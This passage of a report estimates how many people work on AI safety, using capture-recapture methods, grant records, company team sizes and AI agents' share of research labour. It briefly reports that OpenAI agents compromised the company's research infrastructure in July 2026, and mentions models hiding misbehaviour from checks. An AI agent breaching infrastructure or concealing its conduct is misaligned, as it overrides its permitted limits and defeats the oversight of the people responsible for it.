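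Choosing a model is a problem even for experts. The British government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 modern slavery victims, based on six lists. Silverman, who made the estimate, later reported that a small share of the possible models give rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of them (Silverman, 2019, *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*).

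Published counts of AI safety researchers already differ by more than a factor of two, so a careful capture-recapture study could be useful even if its estimate were off by that much, particularly if it showed how the total changes under different assumptions.

### A rough figure for AI safety

The published figures allow only a crude calculation. McAleese's 604 technical FTE can serve as the first list and the three-conference study's 954 searchable papers from 2026 as the second, with the 150 papers linked to safety organisations or funders as the overlap. If McAleese's organisations make up the same share of the field as they do of the papers, the field has

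604 ÷ (150 ÷ 954) ≈ 3,800 FTE

This isn't an estimate to rely on. The calculation has at least six faults, and they don't all push the same way:

| Fault | Effect on the 3,800 |
|---|---|
| One author at a safety organisation is enough to link a whole paper | Too low |
| Thanking a funder also links a paper, even if no author is on McAleese's list | Too low |
| The study's organisations include some that McAleese left out, such as Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | Too low |
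| The study missed about 10% of links to organisations | Too high |
| People at safety organisations publish much of their work outside conferences | Too high |
| The study's definition of safety probably covers university research that McAleese would not count | Too high |

Some of these effects are large. If a third of the 150 papers were linked only through a funder, using the remaining 100 would raise the estimate from 3,800 FTE to about 5,800. Correcting for the missed links would lower it from 3,800 to about 3,450. If people on McAleese's list write half as many conference papers per FTE as everyone else, the total falls to about 2,200. That rate is easy to believe, because his list includes forecasters, staff of training programmes and people who test models for governments.

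The estimate of 3,800 is probably too high as a number of FTE. The earlier conversion of conference papers into working time gave at most 2,160 FTE, even on generous assumptions. Adding all 604 of McAleese's FTE, as if none of the people he counted had written any of those papers, brings the total to less than 2,800. As a headcount, 3,800 may well be too low, since the safety papers at the three conferences have an estimated 7,500 authors, though most of them have written only one.

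### How to do the count properly

A proper study would apply one definition to every list. It could count people who, at some point in 2026, spent at least a tenth of their working time on technical research to align, interpret, control or test highly capable AI systems. That minimum follows the OECD's cutoff. Counting everyone active during the year turns a changing population into a fixed one, although someone who started this work in November would have little chance of being on any list.

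Four lists would cover different parts of the field:

| List | Where the names come from | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Team pages of the organisations on McAleese's technical list | Most academics |
| Authors | Safety papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2026 | People who write reports or don't publish |
| Grant recipients | Names in the public records of private and government funders | Company staff |
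| Fellows | Participants and mentors named by training programmes | Established researchers who don't mentor |

These lists are not independent, because fellowships lead to jobs and grants pay for papers. Jones and colleagues advise choosing sources with as few referrals between them as possible and, where that can't be done, recording when and how each person got onto each list. Researchers could then remove a fellow from the overlap if she was on a staff page only because her fellowship had led to the job. Another approach, which Braeye and colleagues trace to the early 1970s, is to merge lists that depend heavily on each other, which here would be staff and fellows, and to repeat the calculation with each list left out in turn.

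Matching should take two steps, as in *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*, which matched two sets of records on crash victims. A program first scored each pair of records on details such as name, age and place, and people then tried to match the records left over. For researchers, the details could be name, institution, co-authors and personal website. A shared name alone shouldn't count as a match. Two people should decide the doubtful cases separately, and the study should give the total under both a strict and a lenient matching rule.

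Someone must also check by hand whether the people on each list meet the definition. Suppose a researcher checks 200 random names from each of the invented lists of 600 staff and 900 authors, and finds that 160 of the staff and 100 of the authors qualify. That leaves about 480 staff and 450 authors. The overlap of 150 is small enough to check in full, and perhaps 145 qualify, because people on both lists are usually committed to the field. The estimate is then 480 × 450 ÷ 145, or about 1,490, instead of 3,600. Without the check, people who don't qualify, such as authors who wrote a single safety paper and moved on, could more than double the estimate.

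Researchers could use the same check to ask people how much of their time they spend on safety. Applying the average to people on no list would be a mistake, because they probably spend less time on it. A cautious study would report full-time equivalents for the people it found and only a headcount for the rest.

Before trusting the total, the researchers could repeat Binette and Steorts's test by using three of the lists to estimate the known size of the fourth. If that estimate was wrong by half, they would have little reason to believe the one for the whole field.

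The best protection against dependence is to make one of the lists a random sample, which is independent of every other list by design, however unrepresentative the others are. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) call such a sample an anchor stream in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. They applied the idea to breast cancer patients in Atlanta, adding a random sample of 200 patients to hospital reports of cancers that had returned.

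For AI safety, the sample could come from everyone who published at the three conferences in 2026 on any subject. Suppose that there are 40,000 such authors, that the four lists already include 2,000 who meet the definition, and that researchers examine a random 5%, or 2,000 authors. If they find 60 who meet the definition but are on none of the lists, the total is

2,000 + 60 ÷ 0.05 = 3,200

with a standard error of about 150. The researchers should judge the sampled authors from their papers and websites as far as possible, because people who work on safety would be more likely to answer a survey about it. This estimate would need no assumption about dependence, but it would cover only people who publish at those conferences. Policy staff, many evaluators and company researchers who don't publish would need a different sample.

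## Estimating the workforce from grants and budgets

Grants pay many of the policy staff and evaluators who never publish at a conference, so funding records can cover people whom author lists miss. A record usually gives the funder, recipient, amount, date and a brief purpose. It almost never gives the number of people the money will employ, so anyone who wants a headcount has to divide the amount by the cost of employing someone. People have described the field by its funding since at least *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which noted that the number of people working in it might matter more.

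### Turning money into people

Suppose that funders award $100 million for AI safety in 2025 (an invented figure). Several adjustments have to come before any division:

| Step | Money left |
|---|---|
| Grants awarded in 2025 | $100M |
| Remove $10M given to a fund on the same list, which granted it again | $90M |
| Remove $20M that multi-year grants will pay out after 2025 | $70M |
| Add $8M that earlier multi-year grants paid out in 2025 | $78M |
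| Remove $18M for computing and events | $60M |

The remaining $60 million pays for salaries, benefits, offices and administration. It funds 400 FTEs if these cost $150,000 a year per FTE, or 200 if they cost $300,000. Skipping the adjustments and dividing the whole $100 million by $150,000 would give 667.

The cost per person is hard to find. McAleese looked at the tax returns of two research charities for *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. His rule of thumb is that an employee costs about twice their gross salary. At an average salary of $125,000, the two ratios would give full costs per employee of $200,000 and about $410,000.

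Those ratios already include computing and events, so the full $78 million in the example should be divided by them, which gives 390 or 190 FTE. Dividing the $60 million by $200,000 would subtract computing twice and undercount the staff by almost a quarter. Both methods count everyone on the payroll, including office managers.

Universities can employ people for much less. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public research funder, announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, enough for at least 500 students over four years. That is at most £58,500 per student per year. Few of those students will work on safety, but the figure shows why an estimate can't use the same cost per FTE for a doctoral programme and a San Francisco laboratory.

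Counting grants is no substitute for this calculation. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, has made over 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. If a year of a grantee's work cost $100,000, the money would have paid for about 350 years of work, or roughly 39 FTE at any one time. The figure for AI alone would be lower, because some of the money went to other causes.

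### Adjusting real records

Adding up grants from different funders can also count the same money more than once. For example, about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the field, so a total that includes both funders' grants counts that money twice.

The LTFF is now closing. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains in *Closing the LTFF* that up to three quarters of its balance will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors fund projects together. The rest will start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million. A dollar from Coefficient could therefore appear in the records of Coefficient, the LTFF, and whichever fund finally spends it.

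Records sometimes give the length of a multi-year grant. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces the text of a 2025 grant in which Coefficient gave that think tank $11,510,081 over two years. Spread evenly, the grant provides about $5.8 million a year, enough for 14 FTE at a full cost of $400,000 each or 29 at $200,000. Counting the whole grant in 2025 would double the estimate for that year and reduce the next year's to zero.

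Separating salaries from other costs is harder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists "general support" as the purpose of nearly every grant, without specifying how much will go to staff. The fund, whose money comes from the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34.33 million in 2025, including $9.71 million in matching pledges that Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Of the $548,000 recommended for METR, which tests AI models, $428,000 is a matching pledge.

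Many of the payments also go to a different organisation from the one that does the work. Ashgro, for example, receives money on behalf of AI Safety Camp and several small research groups. A researcher who matched grants to staff pages by the recipient's name would look for all of these groups' staff on Ashgro's page.

### Funding from 2024 to 2026

McAleese's total for 2024 is $111.2 million. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, gives figures for 2025 and expected figures for 2026. The table combines the two, in millions of dollars, and replaces the bulletin's 2025 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund with an estimate of the AI share:

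| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 63.6 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | not listed | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | not listed | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | not listed | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 | 29 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | not listed | 10 | 20 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10 | not listed | not listed |
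| Long-Term Future Fund | 4 | left out | left out |
| Others | 20.4 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 111.2 | 545 | 1,790 |

Some of these figures are guesses. The bulletin estimated $350 million for Longview, which mainly advises large donors, by doubling the growth in a running total on Longview's website over the first half of the year. It put the year's total for the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, at $250 million when the foundation had announced $130 million in grants. The "Others" row includes an assumed $10 million a year in spending by one small fund, based on the $30 million it has raised in three years. The 2026 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the middle of a $20 million to $40 million range that covers all its causes.

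Estimates of total funding can differ widely even for a past year. A reader of McAleese's overview projected $189 million for 2024, while McAleese later put the figure at $111.2 million. The reader included $30 million from AI companies and $20 million from the British government. He also guessed $30 million for the Future of Life Institute, a charity to which McAleese later assigned $5 million. These three items account for nearly all of the difference.

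McAleese's total also contains a little double counting. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation announced for safety research in 2023 and 2024. Removing half of that $5 million and 40% of the LTFF's grants lowers the 2024 total by about $4 million, to $107 million.

The apparent fivefold rise from 2024 to 2025 is more misleading. McAleese's table omits Longview and Macroscopic, although Longview was already directing up to $30 million a year. The Coefficient rows also differ in scope, because the bulletin added public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) provides a better comparison for technical work. Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, about 3.4 times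 as much.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts Coefficient's total AI giving in 2025 at over $400 million, a figure Coefficient shared privately. This agrees with the bulletin's sum of public grants. But the bulletin found 226 grants, while Coefficient reports more than 200 for technical safety alone. Unless the 25 or so grants outside technical safety averaged almost $10 million each, the public list probably leaves out many small ones.

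Plans for 2026 have also changed quickly. In March Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By May Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor alone. Both statements concern money that Coefficient had not yet given away, so grantees could not yet have spent it on wages.

### Government grants

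The largest recent public programme devoted to alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60.

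The average grant is about £450,000. Assuming the projects last two years and a researcher costs £120,000 a year, the £27 million pays for about 110 FTE. The projects are in eight countries, according to the government's announcement, so these people don't all work in Britain.

The fund's partners include Schmidt Sciences, UKRI and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so adding the £27 million to those organisations' own totals would count some of it twice. The programme also may not repeat every year. The February announcement promised a new round in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

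### People whom grant records miss

AI companies pay their own safety staff out of revenue or investment, so no grant record includes them. McAleese estimated that four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture) together spent $32 million a year on safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He got this by multiplying the size of each team by an average salary and doubling the result. The figure can't help estimate headcount, because converting it back into people would only return the team sizes he started with. He expected the spending estimate to be too low, since companies probably spend more on computing than charities do.

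Governments also employ researchers directly. The UK AI Security Institute pays its more than 100 technical staff from its own budget. McAleese's 2025 list includes 50 technical FTE for the institute.

At universities, grants usually pay for only part of a group's work. A professor may draw her salary from her university's general funds and use a grant for one student and some computing. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $101,000 for a safety group at the University of Toronto, half of it as a matching pledge. At $200,000 per person, this would count as about half an FTE, regardless of the group's size. A better method would be to use the grant to identify the group, then ask its members how they divide their time.

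Keyword searches miss other grants. A grant to METR or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for "general support" mentions neither "safety" nor "alignment". The Alignment Project funded two Stanford physicists for "precision optimisation and symmetry breaking". The British research agency ARIA has a programme called Safeguarded AI, but its *Funded projects* describes the teams by subjects such as category theory and formal verification. Someone searching a national database of mathematics grants would have little reason to identify any of these as alignment work.

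Reading about each recipient works much better. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used the websites of all 89 organisations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round to assign each to one or two causes. It classified $29.4 million, or 86% of the money, as AI funding. Counting only organisations that clearly focus on AI gave $28.2 million, and including every organisation that does some work on it gave $30.6 million. This range is encouragingly narrow, but it would be much wider for a government funder that supports all of computer science.

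### Does the money become work?

Dividing the yearly totals by the two full costs, $400,000 and $200,000, gives an implausible history of the field:

| Year | Grants | FTE, if each costs $400,000 | FTE, if each costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $107M | 270 | 535 |
| 2025 | $545M | 1,360 | 2,725 |
| 2026, expected | $1,790M | 4,475 | 8,950 |

McAleese's 2025 list has 1,093 full-time equivalents (FTE). Of these, 224 are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, and grants don't pay for them. Grants could therefore be paying for at most about 870 FTE.

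The two methods give closer estimates if we assume that recipients spend half of each grant in the year they receive it and half in the next. Under that assumption, they spent about $326 million in 2025, enough for 815 to 1,630 FTE. The low end roughly matches the list, and the high end is plausible if the list is an undercount.

The same method gives between 2,900 and 5,800 FTE for 2026. McAleese's list would reach only about 1,600 even if the whole field had grown by 45% in a year, the highest growth rate estimated for technical staff. Much of the expected money must therefore be going to computing, higher pay or work in later years, or staying in the funders' accounts.

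One reason the money might stay there is a shortage of people to give it away. In March 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 FTE worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders and advisers are included. The bulletin lists 109 staff at 11 funders, presumably using a wider definition. If $1,790 million were divided among those 109, each would be responsible for about $16 million. If it were divided among a core group of 30 to 60, each would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million.

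In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year. At $250,000 per FTE, $30 million would employ 120 people for a year. He writes that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

He was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to make them sound important. 80,000 Hours repeats his argument and discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, but it also reports hearing the same from other major funders. Coefficient's actions are more persuasive. Even though its budget was growing, it closed an open call for proposals to free staff time for finding founders and helping them start new organisations.

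The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced. He could immediately name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away millions after part-time evaluators study applications for a month or two. If that works, he couldn't see why Coefficient needed so many more grantmakers before it could fund the same groups.

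Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other sources, and some could use more but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Others are waiting for a review, or have found new uses for money since their last one. Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers. He added that most of his team's new capacity would go into strategy and creating organisations, work that takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. His reply makes the shortage believable for new projects, but less so for established groups that Coefficient knows well.

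Not all funders think evaluators' hours are the main constraint. Parikh doubts it, and would rather improve the field's ability to notice important ideas that others have missed. The Transformative AI Fund's team thinks the field has plenty of training programmes but too few organisations that can employ the people they train. That fits the gap described earlier between more than 2,000 fellows a year and a few hundred new jobs. More grantmakers would help close the gap only if they could also find founders and experienced managers. *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that no philanthropic field this young has ever successfully absorbed such a large influx of money.

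Money can also raise wages without adding anyone. Coefficient competes for staff with AI companies where safety researchers can earn millions of dollars a year. It is considering raising its pay to compete and expects to help other safety organisations raise theirs. If the full cost of a researcher rose from $250,000 to $400,000, funders would have to spend 60% more to employ the same number of people.

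## Staff and AI agents inside the AI companies

AI companies can outbid charities for safety researchers, but outsiders know very little about how many the companies employ. The companies don't appear to publish the sizes of their safety teams, so McAleese had to guess for his 2025 list. He counted only dedicated safety and interpretability teams, and estimated 40 full-time-equivalent technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Together, these 85 make up 14% of the technical total in his list.

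All three figures are probably too low. They are more than a year old, and one reader had already put DeepMind's team at 40 or more. Safety work has also been spreading beyond the dedicated teams. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had moved safety work deeper into model development and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Some of the people producing that evidence presumably belong to the teams that train the models, so a count of safety teams would miss them.

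Staff also leave, and a list compiled from old papers and profiles can take months to reflect it. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within one week in February. In a group of 15, each departure removes almost 7% of the team until the company hires a replacement, which news reports rarely mention.

### What a wider count would add

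Four other kinds of staff might belong in the count. Post-training teams adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. Safeguards teams build the filters and monitors that stop people misusing it. Evaluation teams test for dangerous abilities, and security teams protect the model from theft and keep AI agents inside the systems where they are supposed to work. There are no public figures for the size of these groups at each company, although Arb Research guessed that the industry's post-training teams total more than 500 FTE.

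An invented company shows how much they could matter:

| Group | People | Share of time on safety | FTE | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 40 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| Evaluation | 20 | 100% | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards | 60 | 100% | 60 | 120 |
| Post-training | 100 | 25% | 25 | 145 |
| Security | 80 | 25% | 20 | 165 |

McAleese's method would give this company about 40 FTE. A broad count of technical safety would give 165, and a headcount of everyone involved would give 300. The best count of people working on alignment is probably 65, from the research and post-training rows. It leaves out work on filters and locks because they don't change what a model tries to do.

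The 25% for post-training is the hardest figure to defend. Companies first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and therefore easier to sell. An engineer who spends a day improving the feedback has done both safety work and product work, and dividing her day between them may not produce a meaningful number.

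### What the companies publish

Published papers are the easiest evidence to find of what company safety teams do. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, by Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers that one of the companies posted on its website or whose first author worked there, provided they concerned ways of developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. This scope is wider than alignment but excludes work on systems already in use.

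They found 80 papers and gave each one a single category:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Models trained to misbehave for study | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 |

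Human feedback is the largest category of safety research that the companies publish. It is close to what post-training teams do, and McAleese left most of those teams out, so his list may cover this category worst.

An earlier version of the mapping included only 61 papers because a bug in the code excluded some that belonged. Fixing it raised the total by 31%, an increase that did not reflect any new work by the companies.

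A company can also have staff working on a topic without publishing any papers about it. It might withhold a result because it would help competitors build more capable models, because a foreign government could use it, or because nobody wanted to spend weeks writing a paper. These reasons apply to some topics more than others. Delaney, Guest and Williams consider interpretability relatively safe to publish, while some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to get around the defences. Estimates of team size based on papers will therefore tend to include interpretability researchers and miss the people who defend models against misuse. McAleese relied partly on papers, and his list gives interpretability as Anthropic's main activity.

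### The share of company research that is about safety

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) tries to measure the share of each company's published research that concerns safety. It uses 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

He gave only the titles to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, and asked for the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to one or zero, so each item counted as either safety or not. He then fitted a curve of connected straight segments to each company's results over time, with 90% confidence intervals.

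The rounding discards some information. If the model gave a post a 45% chance of being about safety, 30% capabilities and 25% something else, Finke would count the post as non-safety even though safety was the most likely topic.

Anthropic's share fell, which surprised Finke most, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. He concluded that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023. He acknowledged that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, which isn't surprising with so few posts. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so a single post can move its share for a year by around 17 percentage points.

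Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a more serious problem with the Anthropic result. Finke hadn't searched the company's separate alignment blog, and many of its safety posts appear only there. He agreed that a second version should include the blog. Until one does, the fall at Anthropic is weak evidence.

DeepMind's safety share has a different bias, because the company publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models, and every such paper lowers the share. One commenter thought the important question was how much of the work on the most advanced language models concerns safety. The commenter thought outsiders can't answer it because companies publish so little of their work on making these models more capable. Finke had expected at least the successful results to come out after about six months, but the commenter said they rarely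 do.

Even with a complete collection and a perfect classifier, the share of publications would be a poor guide to the share of staff. It depends on how much each group publishes:

safety share of papers = (safety staff × papers per safety researcher) ÷ all papers

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, who publish one paper a year for every five people, and 900 other researchers, who publish one for every 45. Each group publishes 20 papers a year, so safety accounts for half of the company's papers but a tenth of its research staff. If the company later lets the others publish twice as much, the safety share of papers falls from 50% to 33%, though nobody has changed jobs. Finke suspected that something like this had happened at Anthropic, as the people who build its products became more vocal.

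He also counted a front-page blog post and an entry in a paper index equally, which he called the biggest fault of the analysis. He suggested weighting each item by its number of authors, which would help a little but would still leave out research that the companies keep private.

### Agents that do research

The number of staff is a rougher measure of a company's research labour than it used to be, because researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents. These are programs built on language models that write code, run experiments and carry out other long tasks with little supervision.

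OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on its researchers' use of AI. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher by AI use was using more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These amounts are at customer prices, so OpenAI's own costs may well be lower. Until June, AI agents had worked fewer hours in total than OpenAI's research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

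The numbers had grown again by November, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. The rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

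At $2,400 a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year would use $600,000 of AI. The full cost of employing that researcher at a safety charity might be $200,000 to $400,000 a year, so counting staff leaves out the larger expense, the spending on AI.

Adding the agents to the FTE total would be a mistake, however, because their running time doesn't measure how much work they get done. If OpenAI's 15 safety researchers used agents as much as their colleagues did in October, their agents would run for a total of 85 workdays each day, and the team would seem to have grown to about 100. An agent that runs all night and fails adds a workday or more to the count but produces nothing. Another might finish in 20 minutes what would take a person three hours, and would then count for much less than the labour it saved. We also don't know whether safety researchers use agents as much as other staff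 do, because OpenAI's figures cover its whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The growth rate also depends on the measure. Between mid-August and October, the dollar value of the median researcher's use quadrupled, while average agent running time per researcher rose by only 84%. Part of this gap could come from comparing a median with an average, or from agents doing more expensive work per hour.

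Success rates are more informative. When given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46%, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of the difficult coding tasks needed to run finished models.

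### How much an agent adds

Companies and outside evaluators have tried to measure the gain from agents in several ways, with very different results:

| Measure | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | Anthropic | 8 times |
| Running time of agents per researcher, October 2026 | OpenAI | 5.7 workdays a day |
| Staff's estimate of their own output with AI, March 2026 | Anthropic | 4 times |
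| Improvement on benchmarks compared with the historical rate | Anthropic | 1.9 times |
| Headcount that staff would trade for agents | OpenAI | 40%, or about 1.7 times the output per person |

The last row comes from a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. On the simplest reading, six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, so agents multiply each person's output by 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7.

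Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the true gain, and that the fourfold estimate from a survey of 130 research staff is probably somewhat high too. There is good reason to be cautious about such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of how Anthropic's staff use its models and concluded that it offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how badly people judge these things.

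METR estimated the figure of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It measures the speed of progress at one company and doesn't isolate what agents contributed, though METR judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. The estimate covers only clearly defined tasks. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

None of these measures separates safety teams from other staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that nobody knows whether both groups gain equally from AI. They suspect safety research could be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure, especially if a model tries to hide its misbehaviour.

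### An alignment problem given to agents

In April 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of agents as alignment researchers. It gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The score runs from a floor to a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Researchers then ask how much of the distance a new method recovers:

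share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

With an invented floor of 60% and ceiling of 80%, a method that scores 70% recovers half the gap.

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other. They recovered 97%. In the invented example, the humans would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

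However, the agents worked for 800 hours in total, or 100 eight-hour days, while the two people worked for about ten days in total. The difference in cost was smaller. The agents used roughly $18,000 of computing, while a week's work by two researchers would cost between $7,700 and $15,400 at $200,000 to $400,000 a year each, not counting any computing they used. The agents closed four times as much of the gap as the humans, at perhaps twice the cost or less.

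That is an impressive result, and a headcount of the field would have missed almost all of the labour. But it doesn't show that $18,000 now buys a general replacement for two alignment researchers, because the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Those rules mattered because agents can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raises a score, but much of alignment research consists of working out what to measure.

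People still do most of the high-level planning. At OpenAI, it accounted for only a minimal share of what agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic also sees choosing problems and judging results as the main advantage people still have, though it thinks models may acquire that skill too. In one Anthropic test, a Claude model proposed an alternative next step at each of 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. A second Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the proposal to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so the test can compare models with each other but not with people.

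### The time people spend checking

Agents can produce results faster than people can check them, and this limits how much they add. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and an agent completes it 46% of the time. She has to check the agent's work either way, and she does the task herself if it has failed. Delegating saves time on average only if

checking time < success rate × time to do the task herself

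Here the limit is 0.46 × 3 hours, or about 83 minutes. At March's success rate of 23%, it was 41 minutes. If checking takes half an hour, the average task now takes her 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours instead of three, so she does about 1.4 times as much work. This modest gain would be the same whether the agent ran for ten minutes or ten hours. The estimate leaves out the time she spends writing instructions, the mistakes she fails to notice, and the useful work that nobody would have attempted without an agent.

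Staff also spend time intervening in AI agents' work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Checking can also come too late. On October 6 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematics is a favourable case for checking, because an error in a proof is definite once someone finds it, whereas a flawed experiment on whether a model is honest may look like a good result.

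AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic estimates that a Claude reviewer reading every change to its code would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. People would still have had to catch the rest before they reached users.

### What to report beside headcount

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of its effects. One is headcount, which they consider relatively easy for a company to report. They also consider it relatively easy to report how a company divides its computing among different uses and how much of its research budget goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. Records of how researchers spend their time would take more effort. Outsiders could estimate headcount and computing from public sources, and companies could report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

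For safety staff, the most useful additions would be the amount spent on agents and other computing for safety work, and the hours that people spend checking what the agents produce. An invented team shows why both are needed:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 20 | 15 |
| Agent spending per researcher per day | $500 | $5,000 |
| Total agent spending per day | $10,000 | $75,000 |
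| Checking time per researcher per day | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Total checking time per day | 20 hours | 45 hours |
| Agent spending per hour of checking | $500 | $1,667 |

The team's headcount has fallen by a quarter, while its spending has grown more than sevenfold. The last row shows that each hour of checking now has to cover over three times as much agent work. Chan and colleagues worry about this outcome, in which automation leads a company to employ fewer researchers and so leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. The extra load may be harmless if agents have become more reliable, but a company would need to report how many errors slipped through for anyone to know.

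Spending figures would need careful definitions. Prices for the same work change quickly, so a company should report the amount of computing as well as its cost at list prices. It would also have to decide what counts as safety, which can be difficult. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Over the next two and a half weeks, most of the computing for reinforcement-learning experiments on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Counting those runs would make OpenAI's safety effort appear to rise sharply in July and August, though much of the computing went to repairing the company's own defences and perhaps very little to alignment research.

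## Team size and the kind of work teams produce

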